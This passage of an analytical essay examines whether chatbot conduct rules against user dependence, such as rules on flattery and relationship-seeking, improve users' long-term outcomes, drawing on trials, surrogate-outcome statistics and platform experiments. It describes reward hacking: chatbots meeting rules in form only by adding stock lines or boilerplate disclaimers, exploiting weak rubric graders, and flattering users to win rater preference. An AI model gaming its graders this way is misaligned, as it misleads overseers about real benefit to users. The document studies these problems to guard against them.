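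A guideline could have fixed much of the problem with the shopping task. Raters who had the product list and were told to reject any claim not on it would have caught the false 8K claim without a simulated outcome. RLHS is therefore stronger evidence against judging without the facts than against written rules. Raters who judge dependence have no equivalent of the product list, so even with a guideline they may be too optimistic about the effects of a warm response that wishes the user well.

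The forecast behind a conduct rule is harder for a chatbot to influence, because the rule's author made it before the chatbot wrote anything. This gives the forecast the same independence that Liang and colleagues wanted from their simulator, and it is probably the best theoretical argument for training on conduct rules instead of forecasts. The rater must still decide whether the response complied, but a rater is harder to mislead about whether a chatbot asked a question than about how its response will affect the user.

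However, the author's forecast stays fixed while the chatbot changes. Suppose a developer adds 0.3 to the score of any reply that encourages the user to turn to another person. In the message-writing example, coaching replies already suggest talking to the partner face to face, so they now score 0.9, while ghostwriting alone still scores 0.8. But the chatbot could score 1.1 by writing the message and adding a stock line, "It might help to talk to a friend too". If the line makes no difference to the user, the reply is no better for them than ghostwriting alone.

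Suppose the starting chatbot coaches in 49.5% of its replies, ghostwrites without the stock line in 49.5%, and ghostwrites with it in the remaining 1%. The table shows what happens as the developer weakens the penalty for differing from the starting model, which lets training change the chatbot more.

| | Starting chatbot | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that follow the rule | 50.5% | 76% | 94% | Almost 100% |
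| Replies that coach the user | 49.5% | 66% | 45% | 0.2% |

At first the rule works as intended, but as training gets stronger, coaching almost disappears while the compliance rate keeps rising. A developer who tracked only compliance would think the last chatbot was the best.

### Compliance in form only

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained language models on rubrics, which are checklists written for each question. A grader model decided whether a response met each criterion, and the score was the weighted share of criteria it met. Three stronger models then checked the grader's decisions.

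With a weak grader, the chatbot learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. In medicine, among the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required the chatbot to suggest a particular person the user could talk to and explain why, a grader making this mistake might accept "talk to a friend".

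Better grading didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three stronger models preferred the chatbot trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged answers with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot's answers improved by about 1 point for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

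About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can satisfy safety criteria of this kind by adding boilerplate disclaimers, much as the stock line satisfies the rule about friends. Their evidence is correlational, with one training run for each set-up, and the judges without a rubric were also language models. These judges may miss some problems too, though there is no obvious reason they would be biased towards the untrained chatbot.

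A chatbot can comply with a rule about dependence such as "encourage offline relationships" by adding a sentence, but it can't comply with a prohibition such as "do not disparage the user's friends" that way. Prohibitions should be harder to satisfy in form only, but training does little to enforce them if they carry little weight. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, prohibitions and checks of correctness together made up less than 9% of the total weight, and the share of them that responses satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6% during training. The researchers propose giving such criteria more weight but haven't tested this.

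Other researchers try to make the rules harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot can't tailor its answers to one checklist. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria in response to the chatbot's errors during training, while keeping their original purpose. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes looking for defects in the criteria before training starts. A developer could use any of these methods to discover that the chatbot was adding the line about talking to a friend automatically, and could then require a suggestion that fits the user's situation.

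All three methods depend on a judge reading the response. *Rubric Dropout* measures gaming as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge, but warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. A stronger judge may well detect a stock line, but the text doesn't show whether a better suggestion makes users any more likely to talk to their friends.

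## Whether following the rules changes what happens to users

OpenAI's figure of 97% compliance on emotional reliance describes what a chatbot wrote. Using it to conclude that users have become less dependent treats it as a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome. Medical researchers often use surrogates because a trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take years, but some sensible surrogates have misled them.

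### When a surrogate can be trusted

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. A surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome, this means that

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once we know a patient's value on a perfect surrogate, learning which treatment they received shouldn't change our prediction of the outcome. If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for strokes, two patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them took a drug to lower their blood pressure.

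Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those without, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It admitted only patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs in a preliminary phase. Results published in 1991 showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

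The extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it, probably because the drugs could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances. All the patients in the comparison had already shown the improvement that doctors were using as a surrogate for survival.

Rules about dependence often start from a similar correlation. People whose companion chatbots flatter them and disparage their friends may well end up lonelier. But training a chatbot to stop this also changes other things about it that users respond to. A chatbot that suggests a particular friend to call and one that adds a stock line about talking to friends can also have the same compliance rate. If only the first gets people to call anyone, the compliance rate fails Prentice's criterion.

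A developer does not need everything Prentice requires, because it mainly needs to know which of two chatbots is better for users. Training under a rule affects users partly through the behaviour the rule describes and partly in other ways. The compliance rate still identifies the better chatbot unless those other effects run in the opposite direction and are larger, as they were in CAST. Checking this requires measuring both compliance and outcomes, preferably for several pairs of chatbots, since the two measures could favour the same chatbot in a single pair by luck.

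### What researchers have varied

A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots that follow a rule to different degrees and measure how those people are doing months later. Several recent trials have part of this design. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

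Other studies varied things that specifications regulate less directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, MIT and OpenAI) compared text with two kinds of voice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, Google DeepMind) varied what information the chatbot had about the user. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) varied the empathy of a chatbot that coached people to exercise.

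| Trial | People and length | What differed | Published rule on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Yes, both developers discourage flattery |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Strength of relationship-seeking | Yes, OpenAI's section on relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Only loosely, through the more engaging voice |
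| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | Memory of past chats, a user profile, or neither | Not directly |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | 13 people analysed, six weeks | Level of empathy | Partly, through guidance on emotional support |

Trials that compare a chatbot with no chatbot can show whether using the product affects people, but not which of its behaviors a developer should forbid. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, for example, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to a companion chatbot or to word games for three weeks.

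### Flattery

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close to testing the conduct rule "do not flatter". All their chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. The researchers told one chatbot to support users' views. A language model removed any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's replies, much as an editor enforcing the rule would. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, including questionable plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

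People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattering group about 56% of the time. People in the flattering group also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to advice from friends and family.

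The message-writing example assumed this kind of conflict, with one response better at the time and worse later. Raters would probably have got it wrong. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three styles, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Training on those choices would make the chatbot flatter more. Following the published rules against flattery, which were written before the three-week trial, would make it flatter less, and the trial's results favour that direction.

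The effect is small, though, and the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and of the four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only preference for the chatbot's advice over other people's differed significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. Participants with the flattering chatbot felt no less understood by other people and spent as much time with them. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, instructed one chatbot to agree, and edited the agreement out of the other. Most chatbots probably fall between the two, so adding a rule to an ordinary chatbot would presumably have a smaller effect.

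### Seeking a relationship

Kirk and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. They added or subtracted that direction while the model wrote to produce five versions of a chatbot, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm). Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

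The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking version with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one. The first five rows are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
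| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

A rater who judged these chatbots on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warmer ones a month later. The warmer versions also left people more attached. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while enjoyment declined, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one additional person for every 11 when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with political conversations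 with a relationship-avoiding one.

The reasoning behind OpenAI's rule on relationships is that the behaviour it targets increases attachment, and that attachment goes on to harm people. These results support the first step, because chatbots that avoid the behaviour produce less attachment. A month of measurements gave no support for the second. Growing sadness when a conversation ends needn't harm anyone, so it isn't yet dependence. It is another surrogate measure, closer to the outcome than the compliance rate is, but also unvalidated.

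The five versions also show how a rule could backfire while compliance improves. Attachment peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people find an excessively affectionate machine off-putting. Suppose a chatbot starts at +1 and its developer trains it not to claim a special bond or invent a personal history. If it settles at +0.5, graders will correctly report that it breaks the rule less often, but its users may become more attached to it. A rule that made it reserved would make users less attached.

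This is an inference from comparing separate groups, since nobody moved a chatbot from one setting to another under a rule. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, below the level where attachment peaks, so reducing its warmth should reduce attachment. They also found that models had become more relationship-seeking each year, which would bring the typical chatbot closer to that peak, and rules that mostly prohibit blatant behaviour wouldn't stop this trend.

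### The amount of use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025, revised that October), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The revised abstract reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

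Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the conditions, but they detected no difference in how people fared. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use transcripts as a surrogate for effects on users. However, none of the conditions imposed a rule against dependence, and a voice can engage people without flattering them or claiming to be their friend.

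People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so the association doesn't show that extra use caused the worse outcomes. The association could also arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

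The two explanations call for different rules. If heavy use makes people lonelier, a chatbot that avoids flattery but is available all night could still cause most of the harm, and developers should worry about whatever brings people back. If loneliness leads to heavy use, discouraging heavy use could take away something that helps lonely people. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking a random subset of regular users to cut down, or by giving them a daily limit.

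*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year, a much longer follow-up than in the trials. It concludes that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. Surveying people twice helps to establish what came first, but nobody assigned these people to have companions. The study also lost 63% of its sample, and its statistical correction depends on assumptions about the people who never answered the second survey.

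Akbulut and colleagues also found that, over five daily conversations about relationships, people's sense of how close, competent and useful the chatbot was changed mainly with repeated exposure, and less with whether it remembered them. But every group had five conversations, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to the chatbot from the effect of answering the same questions five times.

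In a pilot for that trial, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions in all three groups to prevent this. The change was in effect a conduct rule to protect users. Because the researchers sensibly applied it to every group, the trial can't show whether the rule made any difference.

### What a null result can mean

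Sometimes the trial is too small. Li, Liang and colleagues started with 33 people and analysed 13, mainly because 16 dropped out before they had tried all three versions of the exercise coach. Average daily steps were 4,741 with the least empathetic version, 4,885 with the most empathetic and 5,217 with the one in between. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with so few people the trial could have missed either a useful benefit or a real harm.

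The same trial did find that people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the most empathetic version. The advantage was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, which would add up to almost half a point if it continued for all six weeks. But the researchers tested many measures, and both results were only just significant (p = 0.031 and 0.047). People also switched versions every week, so the effect of one version may have carried over to the next. In addition, intention to exercise is a surrogate for actual exercise.

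Kirk and colleagues' null result is much more informative, because they had enough participants to estimate the average effect precisely. Their interval for emotional health excludes an average change of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. Someone who thinks the danger of warm chatbots has been exaggerated can fairly cite this result. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots didn't differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing.

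But a month is short. If a chatbot steadily reduced its users' emotional health by 0.2 standard deviations over a year, the decline after four weeks would be only about 0.015, well within that interval. The decline may also not be steady. A user who gets help every night with messages to a partner might lose nothing in the first month but find in the tenth that they no longer know how to apologise.

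A precise average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, about three of the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have shown them, and serious harm to all three would hardly change the average. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

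Researchers can look directly for vulnerable groups instead. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of flattery weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, so those traits don't explain the results. The study could still have missed the role of rarer vulnerabilities, such as a developing psychosis, because too few participants would have had them.

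Sample size also limits what the other trials can show. Akbulut and colleagues planned theirs to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as that of flattery on social satisfaction. A null result from a trial of that size rules out a big effect of personalisation over five days, but little more.

A null result may also mean that the rule targets the wrong behaviour. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, what people talked about affected their emotional health slightly more than how the chatbot behaved. Those who spent the month discussing their feelings ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a group who had only one conversation suggests that the people who discussed politics improved and those who discussed their feelings stayed the same. The second group may have missed a benefit, though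 the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of them. A chatbot could follow every published rule on warmth and flattery without changing this difference.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, an earlier study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people report following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. It would therefore be a mistake to explain the null results by assuming that people ignore chatbots' advice. Some of what a chatbot writes does affect people's lives, but it is still unclear which parts a rule needs to control.

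### When a rule harms the user

Following a rule might also leave people worse off. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human can be risky, because many already know this and the reminder may deepen the distress of someone who is isolated. Their argument doesn't rest on a trial, but it applies to OpenAI's approved reply to the user who prefers AI to real people, in which the chatbot says it is there to add to what other people give them. Someone who has just lost their only close friend might take this mainly to mean that they ought to have other people in their life.

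Some experimental evidence suggests that a cold chatbot can hurt users. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions. These participants were self-selected, and the researchers measured only a momentary feeling. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot to avoid anything resembling a relationship might well produce something like the coldest version, and it would score very well for compliance. In the exercise trial, dropout was lowest among participants who started with the most empathetic coach. This suggests that warmth can help people keep doing something good for them, although the groups were tiny.

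Well-meant pushback can also backfire. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that an assistant shouldn't become confrontational whenever a conversation is repetitive, and they cite a social media experiment in which exposure to opposing views could make people more polarised. They also mention studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A rule that ends this relief without replacing it takes a benefit away from the user, who may also move to a companion app with fewer rules. The original developer would then see fewer conversations about attachment and a better compliance rate, but wouldn't know what had happened to the user.

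The averages from the larger trials are more reassuring. Participants who talked to a neutral or challenging chatbot felt less understood than those who talked to a flattering one, but their general emotional wellbeing was no worse. People with relationship-avoiding chatbots were as healthy after a month as those with warm ones, and found their chatbots slightly more engaging with every session. For most people, a modest rule against flattery or intimacy seems to reduce enjoyment somewhat at first and have few other drawbacks. The concern is about a minority whose outcomes the averages would not show.

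Supporters of rules can reply that a rule may have exceptions. Anthropic's guidance on emotional support already allows for one. A developer could add an exception for users who say they have nobody else, telling the chatbot to keep them company and not repeat the suggestion to call a friend.

How much such an exception helps depends on how well the chatbot recognises the people it is meant for. Suppose, with invented values, that suggesting a call to a friend helps the 90% of users who have someone to call by 0.1 and harms the 10% who have nobody by 0.6. The average gain is 0.03, so a trial that measured only the average would show a small benefit. An exception that spares half of the isolated users and nobody else doubles the gain to 0.06. If it also wrongly exempts a fifth of the other users, who say they have nobody when they are having a bad week, the gain falls to about 0.04. Wrongly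 exempting a third of them would cancel the benefit of the exception.

Exceptions also weaken the rule in the cases where its writers most wanted it to apply. A user who says they have nobody else may be someone for whom the chatbot is replacing other people. Whoever writes the exception has to predict whether that person's life will go better if the chatbot keeps them company or encourages them to look for someone. The prediction could be right for most of these users, but none of the trials compared the two policies among people who had nobody.

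### A trial of a rule

None of these trials compared people using a model that a developer had trained under a rule against dependence with people using a model without that training. Ibrahim and colleagues changed instructions and edited replies, and Kirk and colleagues altered the model's internal activity. Both methods isolate one kind of behaviour, whereas training under a rule changes several at once. The other changes may matter, as they did with the heart drugs.

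A developer could run the missing trial by training two versions of the same model, one with the rule and one without, and randomly assigning them to consenting users. It would measure how often each version follows the rule in real conversations, then ask users after six months or a year about their friendships, skills and loneliness, and whether they still approve of how they use the chatbot. Detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, like that of flattery on social satisfaction, would require about 390 people per group at the end. If only 37% answered the final survey, as in the Character.AI study, the developer would have to start with about 1,060 per group, or about 17,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.05. Developers already know how to give different versions to different users, as OpenAI did when it tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group before release, but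 they are not used to keeping people on the same version for a year.

A year is also a long time for a model to stay in use. The models in the trials of flattery and relationship-seeking were already dated when the results came out, and an effect found for one model may not hold for its successor. Repeating the trial with several versions would let the developer check whether larger improvements in compliance go with larger improvements in people's lives. If they did, the developer would have some reason to trust the next model's compliance rate before anyone had used that model for a year.

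Developers who believe a rule helps users may not want to withhold it from anyone, although in CAST the patients who received the placebo did better. They could introduce the rule in stages, applying it to a randomly chosen half of users six months before the rest.

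## Using observed effects as a training signal

A developer could use a trial like that to learn whether to keep a rule. It could also feed the outcomes into training, so that the chatbot learns to write responses that leave people better off months later. The 2026 proposals for doing this are still mostly plans. But websites and apps have tried for years to judge changes by their long-term effects, and have run into many of the same difficulties.

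### Asking users again

A developer could ask users some weeks after a conversation how things turned out, use their answers to score the responses, and train a reward model on the scores. But a rater compares two responses to the same message, while each user receives only one, so the developer has to compare different people who received different responses. Unless the developer assigned the responses at random, those people may have differed from the start.

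Anyone who collects later ratings also has to decide when to ask for them. The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built sorts conversations into nine topics, such as travel, homework and relationships. It asks for a second rating when the user opens a Gmail message on the same topic and more than half of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both. A hotel confirmation might trigger the request, but a quarrel with a partner probably won't, because it doesn't generate an email. Some participants also used chatbots on their phones, where the extension couldn't record anything. Participants gave a second rating to only 39% of the 182 conversations the extension captured.

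The extension doesn't train a model, and the researchers don't assume that the second rating is correct. One participant raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject, which is the kind of correction a developer would want. Another noticed while answering repeated surveys how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and began to discount its praise. That may be a healthier attitude, but the surveys helped cause it, so it is weak evidence about users who never see one. The researchers also couldn't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the event that one should have known.

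Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot providers should offer at least one optional mode optimised and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers only for evaluation, and would later train only on those they had validated. Studies could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with measures specific to the decision in question. The paper doesn't report training or testing such a chatbot.

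Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them that the other person is probably just busy does no harm once, but over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. The paper describes three signals that could be used to penalise this pattern, some much more demanding to obtain than others. The least demanding is a set of markers that a grader can check in a single response, such as whether it invites the user to consider the other person's perspective. These markers are effectively conduct rules, although Anderson and colleagues insist that someone must validate them against outcomes. A more demanding option is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The most demanding is to compare whole histories and favour those that ended in less regret, which requires following people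 until the regret appears.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists have a method for predicting slow outcomes from faster measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2016), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome. They need an experiment that records the early measures, and a separate group of people whom someone has followed for long enough to link those measures to the outcome. If S stands for the early measures, X for what researchers knew about people beforehand and Y for the late outcome, the index is

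$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$$

The researchers learn this function from the second group, then apply it to everyone in the experiment. They estimate the long-term effect as the difference in the average index between the experiment's two arms.

Suppose a developer randomly gives some users a chatbot that writes their messages to a partner and others a chatbot that coaches them. After four weeks, the share of messages written unaided is 30 percentage points higher among the coached users, who also have 0.5 more conversations a week with friends. A separate year-long survey links both habits to relationship satisfaction, measured in standard deviations. All the figures are invented.

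| Early measure | Effect of coaching after four weeks | Link to satisfaction after a year | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages written unaided | +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Conversations with friends per week | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 |

The index predicts a gain of 0.20 standard deviations after a year, and the developer has the number after a month.

For this to be right, the two groups in the experiment must be comparable at the outset, which is the purpose of random assignment. The early measures must also capture the whole effect of coaching, as Prentice's criterion requires. If coaching makes some people feel judged and neither measure detects it, the index will overstate the benefit. Finally, the link found in the survey must hold in the experiment. People who write their own messages may have been more confident to begin with, in which case getting other people to write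 their own wouldn't bring the same benefit.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data from four locations. They set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and learned the link between early and late outcomes from the other three. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants.

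The result is encouraging, but a chatbot developer may release several models in six quarters. Early employment is also the same kind of outcome as later employment, whereas dependence may have no early form to measure if it appears only after many months.

How a developer uses the early measures can also matter. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 study of a company's revenue, found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that simply maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

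Online platforms have tried to predict long-term effects from early measurements more often than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change's early and late effects rarely go in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to find a better early predictor of an outcome than the early value of that same outcome.

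This is good evidence against assuming that short-term measures always mislead. However, two months is a short time, the outcomes were mostly measures such as visits and revenue, and the paper acknowledges that systematic public evidence is scarce. The known exceptions are also uncomfortably similar to flattery. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

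Better statistics can't fully replace long experiments. Researchers tested various methods of estimating long-term effects from ordinary usage data by comparing the estimates with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service. The estimates were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without running at least some long experiments, though even a few are very useful. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, so it is possible to keep people on one version for a long time.

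### How Google measured the effect of its advertisements

Google changed what it launched in search advertising after measuring delayed effects. Showing more advertisements brings in more clicks at first, but users who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them, which Google calls "ads blindness". Ads blindness is hard to measure in an ordinary experiment because the immediate effect of extra advertisements is much larger and varies with the season and other changes to the site.

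Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure how users' past experience changes how often they click. In the first, they gave two groups of users different treatments for a long period, then gave both groups the same treatment. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. To avoid waiting until the end, they also gave the new treatment to a fresh random set of users each day and compared them with users who had received it all along. Both sets received the same treatment that day, so a difference between them reflected past experience.

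Each study usually took about three months, so the team had very few data points. They used simple models to predict long-term effects from the quality of the advertisements, and added those predictions to the criterion Google used to judge changes. In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks advertisements to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. This is the company's own account, but the cut did go against the simple idea that more advertisements mean more money.

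A chatbot developer could copy the design by giving one group of users a chatbot that ghostwrites their messages and another group one that coaches them instead. After six months, the developer would give both groups the same chatbot, with its memory of earlier conversations cleared so that it was the same for everyone. If the first group still asked for finished messages more often, the earlier chatbot would have made that a habit.

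Copying Google's criterion would be a mistake, though. Google eventually lost money when it annoyed users, because they learned to ignore advertisements and clicked less. A chatbot developer could instead gain from making users dependent, because someone who can no longer write to their partner unaided has a reason to return every night. Sigerson and colleagues take as their typical problem predicting how many people will use a service daily in six months, and they suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar one. A chatbot could score well on that measure either by helping its users or by making them dependent.

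### Crediting one response among hundreds

Even with a good measure of how a user's year went, a developer has to work out which responses improved it. Suppose that coaching someone all year instead of ghostwriting for them improves their outcome by 0.20 standard deviations. The developer could detect this with about 780 people by giving each person only one kind of help for the whole year, as in the trial of a rule.

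Suppose instead that it picks coaching or ghostwriting at random each night, hoping to learn the effect of individual responses. Everybody then gets roughly half of each, and only the small differences in their mixtures carry any information. The variance of a user's share of coaching is 1/4 when the developer assigns one kind of help for the year, but 1/(4N) when it chooses separately on each of N nights. The number of people required therefore rises in proportion:

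$$n_{\text{nightly}} = N \times n_{\text{yearly}}$$

With 365 nights, the developer would need about 286,000 people. Even that figure holds only if the nightly effects simply add up, which is doubtful for a habit.

It is therefore far cheaper to learn about a consistent way of behaving than about a single response. But training needs a score for each response. A model that predicts the eventual outcome could fill the gap, and Anderson and colleagues mention a technique called potential-based shaping for using it. If Φ is the predicted outcome, the chatbot receives an extra reward whenever a step changes the situation from s to s′:

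$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ sets how much the future counts. If γ is 1 and the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after the chatbot asks what the user wants to say, the chatbot immediately gets an extra reward of 0.2. When the real outcome arrives, it replaces the prediction, which drops to zero. The extra rewards then add up to a constant that depends only on the starting point, so the chatbot can't increase its total reward just by raising the prediction along the way.

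This guarantee depends on the real outcome eventually entering the reward. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to train on the predictions alone, and the chatbot could then exploit errors in them, as it can exploit errors in raters' forecasts. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't determine what the outcome should be.

The developer may have replaced the model by the time its long-term effects are measured. Sigerson and colleagues describe long experiments in which a company keeps updating the product, so the result reflects several versions. A developer can partly avoid this problem by linking the result to a behaviour, such as writing a user's messages every night, and applying that finding to the next model. But a newer model may write better messages, which could make people more willing to delegate the writing and change the effect.

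### Missing answers and misleading ones

A follow-up survey shown inside a chatbot reaches only people who still use the chatbot. Users who learned from its coaching to write their own messages may have stopped using it, so the survey would miss the coaching's best results. Short experiments on platforms have a similar bias because very active users are more likely to show up during the test. A developer could email people who have left, but many won't reply, and those whose lives have gone badly may be the least inclined to.

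Following someone's relationship also means collecting intimate data, some of it about a partner who never agreed to take part. Gebreegziabher and colleagues stored browsing history on the user's own computer and asked permission each time to share a limited period of it around one event. Some participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that concern about long-term harm must not be used to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data and keeping it briefly. Such safeguards are right, but they leave gaps in the evidence, because people who hide how much they use a chatbot are also unlikely to consent.

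Training on observed effects also requires someone to choose which outcome to use. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as how well a person's life goes over the longer term, and note that an athlete's discomfort in training can contribute to it. On that view, a user coached by a chatbot might score worse on a survey after one month and better after twelve. Another user might gain skill but lose enjoyment, and a questionnaire can't determine how to weigh one against the other. The proposed answer is to let users choose whether the chatbot does a task for them, thinks it through with them or challenges them.

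This would suit the biologist who only wants a chart. But the person asking for nightly messages might also choose to have the task done, and never enter the mode the developer trained for their long-term benefit. Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit both.

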